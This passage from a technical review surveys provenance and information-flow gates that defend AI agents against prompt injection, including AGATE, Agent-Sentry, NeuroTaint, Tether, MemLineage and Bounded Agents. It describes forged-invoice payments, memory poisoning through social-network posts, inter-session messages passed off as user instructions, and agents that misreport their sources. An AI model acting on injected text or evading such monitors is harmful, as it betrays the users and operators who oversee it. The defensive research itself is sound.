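*AGATE* describes a plug-in that checks tool calls in existing harnesses without changing their code. It checks separately whether somebody has authorised a call and whether the data in the call may go to its destination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a password file and to send email, but not to email the passwords.

For the first check, AGATE keeps a ledger. The operator can enter standing permissions, such as payments up to a set amount per call and in total. A user's approval enters the ledger only when the harness reports that the user granted it. Each approval has the form

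(session, *H*(tool, arguments), expiry, uses left),

where *H* is a hash function. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. If the user approves a payment of €480 to Ana's account, a payment to any other account has a different hash and needs a new approval. So does the same payment with a reference line added.

Three uses would let the agent pay Ana three times. AGATE therefore keeps a second ledger, which groups calls by what they affect, such as a file or a recipient, and requests another approval when the same effect comes up again. The grouping is mechanical, so it could treat two genuine invoices from Ana as a repeat.

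The second check matches content. When the agent reads a file, a web page or a tool's output, AGATE cuts the text into windows of 12 characters and stores a hash of each window with its source. It also stores file paths. When a later call would cross a protected boundary, for instance by sending data out of the agent's workspace, AGATE searches the parts of the call that carry data for the stored windows and paths. A match shows only that the call and the source share some text. The operator's policy determines whether text from that source may go to that destination.

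The importance of this matching depends on the operator's list of permitted tools. In tests with 22 tools allowed in advance, 23 of AGATE's 28 refusals came from the data checks. With no tools allowed in advance, 11 of 19 refusals came from the authorisation check.

Matching can miss links when content has been transformed, and *AGATE* records one such case. Matching also finds links that don't matter. In one round of tests, AGATE searched the fields where the agent describes or justifies a call, and refused four calls because the description repeated something the agent had just read. Searching only the fields that carry data removed all four refusals.

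Legitimate reuse of text is harder to exclude. AGATE refused eight calls across six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five refusals occurred because the agent reused a file's contents as the task required. Two came from confusing files with the same name, and one applied the policy correctly. The paper doesn't report how many of the six tasks failed as a result, and an agent can sometimes finish another way.

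The researchers connected AGATE to three production harnesses, but it could block calls during the tests only on DeepSeek Harness. On OpenCode and OpenClaw, it recorded its findings and let the calls run. In 12 scenarios with business tools such as refunds and mailbox cleaning, the call under study occurred at least once in all 12 on OpenCode and in two on DeepSeek Harness. One of those two was a legitimate message to the right person. The comparison can't show how many calls AGATE itself prevented, because in those rounds the instruction carrying the scenario's content reached the agent only on OpenCode.

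### Asking the model for its sources

Text matching can trace a copied value to an email, but not a value the model has calculated or reworded. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds fields to every tool's input form, which the model must fill in with where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs.

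The answers form a graph with the user's request and each tool call as its points. An arrow runs from a source to every call that used a value from it. The graph also gives each value an untrusted depth:

- A value from the user or a trusted tool has depth 0.
- A value from an untrusted source has depth 1 plus the greatest depth among the values the agent used to fetch that source.

The account number in Ana's email has depth 1, because the agent found the email using the user's own words. If the email contained only a link and the agent took the number from the linked page, the depth would be 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as the mark of an injection that has passed through several sources, although many legitimate invoices also arrive as links.

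A model that has followed an injection may also misreport its sources. Agent-Sentry therefore searches the text of earlier untrusted results for each value. This search can expose a number that the model attributes to the user but that also appears in an email. If the model names a source that matches nothing in the graph, the source is unknown and "treated as adversarial" in later checks. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these measures reduce but do not eliminate reliance on the model's account.

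Agent-Sentry checks whether the graph resembles those of earlier legitimate runs, not whether it leads back to a principal. A classifier trained on past runs allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the software checks whether the sensitive values appear in a list from earlier legitimate runs and come from a source it can verify. A language model judges the remaining calls, which made up 3.1% of decisions in the main test.

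Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs through the system, so "allowed" in these results means that the system blocked no call in a legitimate run:

| Test | Legitimate runs allowed | Attack runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, on tasks not used in training | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Language-model judge alone, same benchmark | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training only on their own benchmark | 64.4% | 90.9% |
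| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with hand-written detectors fitted to the test runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's summary cites the last row. Sequeira and Iqbal defend it as a fair comparison with systems such as CaMeL, whose policies also draw on the full benchmark, but it is weak evidence of performance on new tasks. The third row is more informative. The drop to 64.4% occurred largely because users in AgentDojo and AgentDyn leave sensitive values to a document, as in "pay the invoice Ana sent me", whereas users in the new benchmark usually state at least one such value themselves. The classifier had learned to treat an action as suspect when all its sensitive values came from a document.

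The judge's score in the second row suggests that the provenance graph added little accuracy on that benchmark. The graph did save time, because most decisions needed no further model call, and it made the system rely less on a model that reads attackers' text. The judge's score depended on a carefully tuned prompt. With a plainer prompt, the same judge allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

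### Tracing meaning and influence in finished logs

An injected instruction can change what an agent does without any of its words appearing in the resulting call. Suppose a fake policy email tells an agent to forward customers' messages to an outside address. The forwarded messages contain nothing from the fake email's text, so comparing the texts finds no link. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to find such links in the full log of a finished run, including the model's written reasoning.

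NeuroTaint first looks for content that moved from an outside source into a consequential call, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It adds a unique code to the text a tool returns, where it can, and checks whether the code turns up in a later call.
2. It measures the longest sequence of characters that the source and the call share, in order, as a fraction of the shorter text. A fraction of 0.15 normally counts as a link.
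3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. This can catch a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison for separate parts of a long document, in which a short injection would otherwise have little weight.

If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the call. It replaces the source in the log with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model predict, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would still have made the call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint treats the source and the call as linked.

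NeuroTaint also saves labels alongside an agent's stored notes. If the agent saves a confidential forecast on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, the label returns with the note, and the tests can compare the report with the original document.

To test this, Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half with a real link and half without. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, the trust-label system:

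| Error | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real links missed, out of 200 | 13 | 92 |
| False links reported, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. FIDES is a gate whose labels record what could have influenced a call, so it flags many calls that nothing harmful reached. It also raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Those 40 misses may reflect how the researchers connected FIDES to the frameworks more than how FIDES works. On two benchmarks by other teams, which test for unsafe actions instead of links, the two systems scored almost the same.

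NeuroTaint's errors follow from its methods. It wrongly reported a link in all 14 scenarios where the call and the source only shared a topic. Of the 13 links it missed, ten involved content that had become hard to recognise after being repeatedly paraphrased or stored in memory, and three involved influence without shared content. The agents in this test ran on the small model gpt-4.1-mini. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the expected links, though Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often stopped before the consequential call, leaving no link to find.

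NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so its checks, which average about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, don't slow the agent down. A better reason not to use it to block actions is that a real link may be legitimate. Ana's account number does travel from her email into the payment, and NeuroTaint should report that link, but a system that stopped at every reported link would block her payment. Cai and colleagues leave it to the user or a second model to decide whether a reported link is harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 reported links, it judged 179 of the 187 real ones unsafe and dismissed all 16 false ones. But the benchmark counts every real link as one to block, so the test doesn't show how the reviewer would treat a legitimate payment like Ana's.

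### Watching processes, files and network calls

Lineage is harder to see in programming agents because a single tool call can run a whole script. The harness records the command, but the script may open files and contact websites that don't appear in the command. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) observes what the script does by recording its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system.

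Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds outgoing network requests until it has checked them. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes. Otherwise it discards them.

Suppose an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report and then runs the same upload command again. Tether should allow the first upload and refuse the second. In simplified form, its rules are:

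- Reading a file: ℓ(context) ← ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(file)
- Copying a file: ℓ(copy) ← ℓ(original)
- Uploading a file: allow only if ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(file) is public, or the destination is an approved one

The copy in the second step makes the report confidential, so the second upload fails. The context label doesn't rise, because the agent has copied the inventory without seeing its contents. FIDES gets a similar benefit from hidden variables.

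System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used their contents. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether links the two files as if data had passed between them. This avoids missed links but creates some false ones.

The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which software can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy's 24 rules, including that no sequence of allowed actions can bring data marked secret into the agent's context. The proofs assume that Tether has interpreted the system calls correctly, which the researchers could test but not prove. They tested it with randomly generated file operations whose lineage was known, and with an attacking agent that tried to get past the monitor. As they fixed the gaps these tests exposed, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions.

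Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for programming agents. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

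Only 17 of Tether's 74 wrongful blocks came from how it tracked what the agent had read. A typical cause was a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if nothing from them appears in the results. In the other 57, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted a website that the task didn't mention, and Tether applied the policy as written.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action. The researchers excluded runs that used databases or background processes, although a stricter policy can block those. They also excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as planting malicious code in a file the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a person or a model to read the content. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless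 ones, so it would probably block more harmless runs on new kinds of work.

Even 4.7% is a lot when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained an attack and Tether blocked every one, about 98% of the runs it blocked would still be harmless.

### What a wrong link does

The four systems differ in what they observe, and their errors differ accordingly:

| System | Evidence for a link | Links it tends to miss | False or harmless links it tends to report |
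|---|---|---|---|
| AGATE | Shared text or file path | Transformed content | Ordinary reuse of a file's contents |
| Agent-Sentry | The model's own account, checked against the text | Sources the model reports wrongly | Values the user left to a document |
| NeuroTaint | Similar wording or meaning, or predicted influence | Content paraphrased many times | Two texts on the same topic |
| Tether | A program read one file before writing another | Flows through untraced channels, unless the policy blocks them | Files that a program opened but didn't use |

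The effect of a missed or false link depends on whether the gate allows or holds calls by default. AGATE's content matching and Tether's upload rule allow a call unless they find a link to protected or untrusted data, so a missed link lets an attack through and a false link stops legitimate work. When the operator hasn't allowed a tool in advance, AGATE's approval ledger instead holds a call until it finds a matching approval. In that case, a missed link stops a call the user wanted, and a false link would let through a call that nobody approved.

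Suppose the software fails to connect the account number in a payment with Ana's email. A gate that blocks only values known to be untrusted would allow the payment, even if the number belonged to a thief. A gate that requires an accepted source for every value would block even a legitimate payment to Ana. Agent-Sentry uses both defaults. It counts an unknown source against a call, but the version with hand-written detectors allows a call when no rule applies.

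A stop-on-broken-lineage rule blocks any action that can't be traced to an authorization, so a tracking method that records too many links can let through actions the rule should stop. Tether assumes that every file a program read influenced what it wrote. This is a cautious assumption when the aim is to keep secrets from leaking, but it would be unsafe for tracing authority. The user's request is in the agent's context at every step, so every action would appear to descend from it.

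NeuroTaint's test of influence has the same problem if a gate uses it to check whether the user authorised an action. Without the user's request, the agent would not have opened Ana's email, so it would not have forwarded the mailbox. Both the payment and the forwarding depend on the request, but the user authorised only the payment.

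## Memory, scheduled turns and messages between agents

So far, every trace has begun with a request the user had just typed. Many agents also run when a timer starts a weekly job, an incoming email sets off a routine, or another agent sends a message. The newest text in the agent's input then comes from software, so a gate has to look further back for the authority.

An automated turn's authority can only come from something a principal did earlier, such as setting a timer, writing a rule or handing a task to another agent. The turn therefore has a trusted origin only if the harness has a record of that act and can establish that it still applies.

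### Timers and triggers

Suppose the user says on Monday, "Every Friday, pay any invoice Ana has sent me." On Friday the harness starts a turn by itself. To trace the payment to the user, the gate needs the exact wording of Monday's instruction, the identity of the person who typed it, any limits on amount or duration, and evidence that nobody has cancelled it since.

A scheduled turn's origin can disappear when the turn starts, if the harness inserts the scheduled text as though the user had just typed it. In Hermes Agent, a harness from Nous Research, a recurring prompt enters the conversation as "a plain user-role message", according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. In the documentation's example, the prompt begins with a label identifying it as a recurring instruction, so the model can distinguish it from a message the user typed, but a gate that checked only the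 message's role could not.

Hermes Agent checks more carefully whether a recurring instruction still applies. It stores the instruction in a database, separately from the conversation. In its messaging service, resetting or leaving a conversation cancels the instruction, and reopening the old conversation doesn't revive it. If a prompt is already on its way when the user resets, the harness checks again that the instruction still applies just before the agent runs.

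OpenClaw, a harness for personal assistants, wakes the agent periodically to work through a file of standing tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied the version of 24 January 2026 in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). By default, these background turns ran in the same session as the user's conversation, and the model processed their prompts like any other user message. The chat window didn't show the prompts or the tool calls, and it showed no output from the turn if the agent found nothing worth reporting.

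The agent could also edit the file of standing tasks. If it followed an injected instruction to add a task, later background turns would carry out that task as routine work. A trace that ends at the file is therefore incomplete, so the harness must also record who last changed the file.

Scheduled jobs in OpenClaw can start each run with a new transcript, so text the agent read on Thursday doesn't carry over into Friday's job. The harness also offers sessions that keep context between runs, so that a daily report can build on the previous one. Any untrusted text in that context carries over too.

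An event trigger needs two records, one for the user's rule and one for the event. If the rule is "When an invoice from Ana arrives, pay it," the rule authorizes the payment, and the email triggers it and supplies the details. If the harness merges them into one message, the trace fails because the email's text appears to be part of the user's order. A gate that uses trust labels, like FIDES, would refuse the payment unless the harness hid the email from the planner, because the email is in the agent's context from the first step. Anyone whose email matches the rule can start the agent, so the rule should test something harder to forge than the sender's displayed name.

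Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a much narrower trigger. One session can ask for a notice when another session on the same machine finishes its work. The harness sends the notice once, and drops the request if nothing has happened within 12 hours. The notice can start a new turn, but an outsider can do little to influence it.

### Saved notes and summaries

Suppose the agent saved Ana's account number in March and uses the note for a payment in June. The gate needs a record of whether the user dictated the number or the agent copied it from an email, and which email. Agents usually lose this information because they save notes as plain text in a file. SPA preserves it by keeping a stored value's original label. Without such a record, a model cannot check who supplied a note's contents, and in Leong's deletion tests models often acted on such notes anyway.

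Zhang and colleagues measured how easily outside claims become an agent's own notes. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and let OpenClaw agents browse it in the background. Some posts contained false claims about software security, finance or academic references, but no injected commands. The false claims affected up to 61% of the agents' later answers in the same session, and apparent agreement among other users had the strongest effect. Routine saving moved up to 91% of the false content into long-term memory, and this content influenced up to 76% of answers in new sessions.

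These rates are the highest across conditions, not averages. False claims still reached new sessions when the researchers mixed them with ordinary posts and let the harness trim old context. Zhang and colleagues call the process "source laundering" because the agent later presents a stranger's claim as its own knowledge. OpenClaw's developers have since proposed removing uneventful background turns from the transcript, but the researchers argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and conversation share memory.

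Summaries also mix sources. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the harness replaces the older part with a model-written summary. Suppose the user said "never pay more than €500 without asking me", and an email from Ana's address said her bank details had changed. The summary may state both in the same neutral voice, or leave out the user's limit.

A single label doesn't work for a summary that mixes the user's instructions with text from an email. If the gate treats the summary as trusted, the email gains the user's authority, and if it doesn't, the limit the user set loses its authority. The harness can avoid this by keeping the user's instructions word for word outside the summary and recording which messages each remaining statement came from. Hermes Agent does the first of these for recurring prompts, which it stores in a database so that they survive when the conversation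 is shortened.

### MemLineage

In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), each entry in the agent's memory lists its writer and its parents, which are the entries that were in the model's input when the agent wrote it. The writer signs the entry, and an append-only log records it. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place.

Each entry has a trust level from 0 to 3. Level 0 is trusted, level 1 is derived from trusted entries, level 2 is derived from untrusted ones, and level 3 is external. A weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 estimates how much parent *p* influenced the new entry *c*. The level of the new entry is

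trust(*c*) = max over all parents *p* of [*w*(*p*, *c*) > τ] × trust(*p*),

where the bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A new entry is therefore as untrusted as the worst parent that clearly influenced it.

It follows that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link is strong. The entry at the start of the chain has level 2 or 3, and each strong link passes on at least that level, so the last entry has it too. The guarantee depends entirely on the weights. The simplest option gives every parent a weight of 1. A second option has another model score each parent's influence, and in one of the paper's scripted examples these scores fall with every rewrite:

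0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the entry loses its label at the fifth rewrite. It then has no strong parent, so the rule assigns it level 0, the level for fully trusted text, even though an outsider wrote it.

When the agent proposes a consequential call, the gate looks up the levels of the entries the call draws on. It can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entries and have the agent try again. It can also replace a single value. For example, if an untrusted note supplied the recipient of a payment but a trusted bill lists a different one, the gate uses the recipient from the bill.

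Ouyang and Hou first tested three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped a stranger from writing directly to memory, but failed when the poisoned entry carried the agent's own signature or when the agent had itself summarised hostile text. MemLineage stopped all three attacks. Because the attacks were scripted and involved no language model, this result confirms that the software follows its rules.

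In a test with real models, the agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and recalled the summary in another. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex made the unwanted call in 5 of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither model made the call with MemLineage, but the samples are small. A third model, gpt-5.2, never made the call even without a defence.

The researchers also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo with an agent that they had told to trust records in tool results:

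| Gate's response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Replace the value | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Retrying caused many more blocks because the model kept attempting the injected payment. Replacing the value worked better, but the trusted values came from the benchmark's answer key. AgentDojo also doesn't test memory between sessions. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete provenance chain, so researchers have to build their own tests.

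MemLineage also has known gaps. For example, it trusts a note if the agent doesn't name the note's parent and the harness has no recent retrieval to infer one from. Ouyang and Hou's stricter settings close this gap by refusing consequential actions based on notes without parents. But a reminder that the user dictated has no parent either, so the strict setting blocked one of the four harmless workflows in the tests. To avoid this, the harness would have to record the user's original message as the note's parent.

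### Messages from other agents

If a bookkeeping agent tells a payment agent to pay Ana €480, the gate needs a record of which agent sent the message, which principal it was acting for, what that principal allowed it to do, and where the amount came from. A harness can lose all of this by storing the message under the wrong role.

Until February 2026, the OpenClaw harness stored messages from other sessions with the role "user" and no record of their origin, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026). One agent could therefore give another an instruction that looked as if a person had typed it. Version 2026.2.13 fixed the flaw. For anyone unable to upgrade, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455 · Npm · Openclaw* advises against relying on the role alone to decide what authority a message has.

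According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, the harness currently marks messages from another session as distinct from user messages, in both the model's input and the stored transcript. The receiving agent "should treat them as tool-routed data", but this is only guidance for the model. To enforce it, a gate would have to read the stored mark. The mark must also be hard to forge. The NixOS security tracker lists another OpenClaw flaw, present before version 2026.3.28, in which the software used the connecting program's description of itself to determine who could set certain provenance fields.

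Claude Code enforces more of the distinction in software. A message from another session never counts as the user's consent, so it can't answer a permission prompt. Commands in the message arrive as plain text, and the harness doesn't run them. Any action the message leads to still needs the receiving session's permissions. The user can also set the harness to hold incoming messages for approval or to refuse them. Other protections depend on the model. For example, Anthropic instructs Claude not to change permission settings at another session's request, and not to ask another session for an action that its own session blocked.

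These messages include the sender's name and text but not its conversation history. The message to the payment agent would show that the bookkeeping agent supplied the €480, but not whether the figure came from the user or an email. The record of authority can therefore be sound even when the data can't be traced back past the sender.

If three agents report the same account number but all read it in one forged invoice, they count as only one source. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, therefore count the smallest number of independent parties that an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all support for a claim. In their system, a copied record inherits the origin of the text it repeats. Independent support may also be rare. Among 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about three-quarters of the listings rested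 on a single authority.

### Limits on delegated authority

Even a correctly marked message can come from an agent that an attacker controls. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) limits what such an agent can do by narrowing its permissions at every handover, as Rajagopalan and Rao's signed chains do. It also adds a list of forbidden combinations of actions, which can only grow along the chain. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, but not both in one session. Budgets for potential damage, irreversible actions and the number of handovers also pass down the chain, and no agent can raise them.

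Before each action, software outside the model makes six checks:

- The acting agent has a verified identity in the chain.
- The action is within the agent's permissions and budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
- The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
- A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
- The log is available to record it.
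- The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided the list of combinations is complete and the software checks actions one at a time. On InjecAgent's 544 data-theft cases, the complete list blocked every attack, but removing one pair from it let 39.9% succeed.

One test on AgentDojo assumes that the attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the software inserts the attacker's call from the benchmark's answer key, so the result hardly depends on whether the model would have resisted the injection. Across 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, the success rate of attacks that send data or money out fell from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for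 attacks that tamper with records.

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14, the attacker used the same type of call as the task needed, such as creating a calendar event. The other four exploited a pair missing from the list. An attacker who adapted to refusals or spread malicious calls across a long task might succeed more often than these attacks, which each inserted a single call.

A separate test measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task while an injection was present:

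| Setting | No checks | All checks, nobody to approve | All checks, simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The completion rate, weighted by number of cases, fell by 13.9 percentage points when nobody was available to approve and by 8.6 points with simulated approval. The 13.9-point drop is more relevant to jobs that run overnight. The results also depend on rules that Muruaga wrote for each setting.

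AgentDojo has only one agent, so these figures provide little evidence about delegation. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and all of them ended as expected under the rules. The design doesn't check whether the account number in a permitted payment is correct. It also keeps no record of earlier actions after a session ends, so an agent that reads a confidential file in one session and emails it in the next passes the checks. Muruaga writes that closing this gap requires a lasting record of lineage across sessions. MemLineage keeps this kind of record for notes.

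### How labels spread through a group of agents

If agents pass labels along with their messages, label creep can spread from one agent's conversation to the whole group. Gregory, Domico and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated this spread in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) to find out how much the arrangement of the agents can limit it. The simulation contains no language model, and its labels mark sensitive data, not untrusted data.

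A task in the simulation is a random graph of tool calls, in which an arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's output. Most experiments used 1,000 graphs with 20 calls each. The software randomly assigns each call to an agent. Some calls bring in sensitive data, which gives the agent a high-sensitivity label. The agent keeps that label for the rest of the task and attaches it to everything it sends. An agent that only relays a labelled message also acquires the label.

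The researchers compared a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, with a ring, a star around a central coordinator, a hierarchy with managers, and five random networks. They also built an ideal network for each task, with a direct connection wherever one agent needs another's output and no others. The measure of lost utility is

loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a high-sensitivity label ÷ all tool calls.

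Networks with more direct connections lost less. The rank correlation between loss and density (the share of possible connections that exist) reached −0.96, though it is based on only nine networks. With few connections, messages have to pass through intermediaries, which pick up labels and spread them. In a star, for instance, nearly everything passes through the coordinator. The differences were modest. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the star's loss was about 5 percentage points above the ideal network's, the hierarchy's about 4 and the ring's about 3.

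Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each one keeps a separate context. But a mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections to monitor, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped as well. For example, a firm could have one agent handle all its bank data.

Even the ideal network could not prevent the loss, because a call that needs sensitive data must run under that data's label however the agents are connected. Part of the loss also follows from its definition, which counts the calls that introduce the label. If 10 out of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% in any network. The measure counts calls that a policy might block, so the share of work that a real gate would stop could be much lower.

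Trust labels combine by the same rule, so they should spread through a network similarly, although the share of calls that bring in untrusted data may differ. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For trust labels, that means endorsement, which the user may not be there to give during an automated turn.

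## What happens when the trace breaks

When a trace fails, a gate can end the run, deny one call and let the agent continue, hold the action until somebody decides, have the agent repair or redo the step, or undo something already done. The best choice depends on why the trace broke and how far the task has got. Premise 4, that a wrongful stop does less harm than a wrongful act, also depends on this choice, because the response largely determines how much harm a stop does.

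### Five kinds of break

| Break | Example from Ana's invoice | What could restore the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Record missing | The harness crashed before it noted which email supplied the account number | Reading the email again and recording it |
| Signature invalid | The stored copy of the email no longer matches its fingerprint | A fresh copy from the mail server, after somebody has looked into the mismatch |
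| Record stale | The user's approval of the payment has expired | A new approval |
| Sources mixed | A summary merges the user's €500 limit with a sentence from the email | The original messages |
| Source unknown | The account number matches nothing the agent has read | A trusted record of the number, or a question to the user |

In all five cases the record is defective. A gate also stops an action when the record is complete but leads to a party without authority, as with the line in Ana's footer. Repairing the record would not help in that case or with the bank's request for a code.

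An invalid signature may mean that someone has tampered with the record, so the agent shouldn't retry with the same record. A stale record is usually not a sign of tampering. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles staleness by giving each decision two version numbers, one for the agent's history and one for the policy and permissions. If either number has changed by the time the resulting call is due to run, the software cancels it.

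When a record is missing, the software can assume the worst case. FlowSh, the shell with trust labels that Kim and colleagues developed at Microsoft, records every file a command opens. These records can arrive faster than FlowSh processes them, so it pauses the command when its buffer is three-quarters full. If a record is still lost, FlowSh treats the command as if it may have read any file on the machine.

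Refusing when in doubt follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle is that a system denies access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in the rules then usually causes a refusal, and the person refused will complain. If the system instead allowed everything that no rule forbids, a mistake would let somebody in, and perhaps nobody would notice. The argument assumes that somebody is there to complain, but when a job runs overnight, often nobody is.

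### What stopping can and cannot enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it. Let *P*(τ) mean that a run τ satisfies the policy. The monitor can enforce the policy only if *P* judges each run by itself, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and

not *P*(τ) ⇒ not *P*(τσ) for every continuation σ.

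Under the last condition, nothing the program does later can make up for a violation. This condition is necessary because the program might end right after τ. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. "Send no message after reading a file" is one, and a monitor can enforce it by recording whether the program has read a file.

In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the service could still arrive at the next step, so the monitor never observes a definite violation.

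"Pay Ana by Friday" is a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone. But a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because the deadline will still pass.

Schneider's analysis also explains some false stops. Whether the footer influenced a payment depends on what the agent would have done with a different footer. A monitor observes only the actual run, so it has to enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every action satisfies every safety property.

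Stopping in the middle of a task can be worse than not acting. Suppose the agent pays Ana's €480 invoice whenever it finds it unpaid, then saves the bank's receipt and marks the invoice as paid. The receipt is untrusted text, so a gate with trust labels might block the agent from changing the firm's accounts after reading it. Ana has been paid, but the accounts still show a debt, so the next weekly run or a colleague may pay her again. If the gate had stopped the agent before the payment, Ana would only have been paid late. A gate that can examine the whole plan, as CaMeLoT does, could find the blocked step before the agent pays.

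Schneider and Richard Schlichting had already dealt with this kind of problem in their work on fail-stop processors in the early 1980s. A fail-stop processor halts when it fails instead of producing wrong results. By definition, other computers must also be able to tell that it has halted and read what it saved in storage that survives the failure, so they can take over the work. An agent that halts after paying Ana should likewise leave a record of the payment and notify someone.

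### Denying one call, or changing it

The gate can refuse a single call and report the refusal to the agent instead of ending the run. Schneider concluded that this doesn't let a monitor enforce any additional policies. It is still more practical, because the agent can look for another way to finish.

Denying a call has drawbacks too. The text that led to it stays in the agent's input, so the agent may try again, as happened in MemLineage's tests. A denial can also leak information, as Chinaei argues in *Causality Laundering* (2026).

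*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can change a program's actions. A truncation automaton can only stop the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can both drop and add them. The paper judges these monitors by whether everything they let out obeys the policy and whether a run that already obeys the policy keeps its meaning.

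In one example, a program acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and then releases it, but a new policy allows only one use. A truncation automaton has to stop the program at the second use, so the program never releases the resource. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the release through. An insertion automaton adds the release itself and then stops the program. Similarly, after an agent makes a payment, a gate could mark the invoice as paid before halting the agent.

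This extra power has limits. Ligatti and colleagues show that if a program may attempt actions in any order, and the monitor must let each valid action through before it considers the next, suppression and insertion automata can enforce exactly the safety properties, just like a monitor that can only stop. These automata can enforce more when something rules out certain sequences in advance, as a fixed plan like CaMeL's would, or when different sequences count as equivalent, such as closing a file once or twice.

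An ordinary agent fits neither situation, because it chooses each step after seeing the previous result. A monitor also can't insert an action without the necessary data. For example, it could add a line to the accounts, but it couldn't enter a bank code it has never received.

### FlowSh: holding changes and asking

A shell lets an agent run programs by typing commands. Like Tether, FlowSh lets a command run but keeps its file changes separate from the real files until it has checked them.

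When the command finishes, FlowSh combines the trust labels of everything the command read and checks each changed file against the policy. If the policy forbids any change, FlowSh asks the user whether to apply all the changes, whereas Tether would discard every change. FlowSh asks only once because applying some changes without the others could leave the files inconsistent. For example, a command might rename a file and update a protected settings file with the new name. If the user says no, FlowSh discards all the changes, including those the policy allows.

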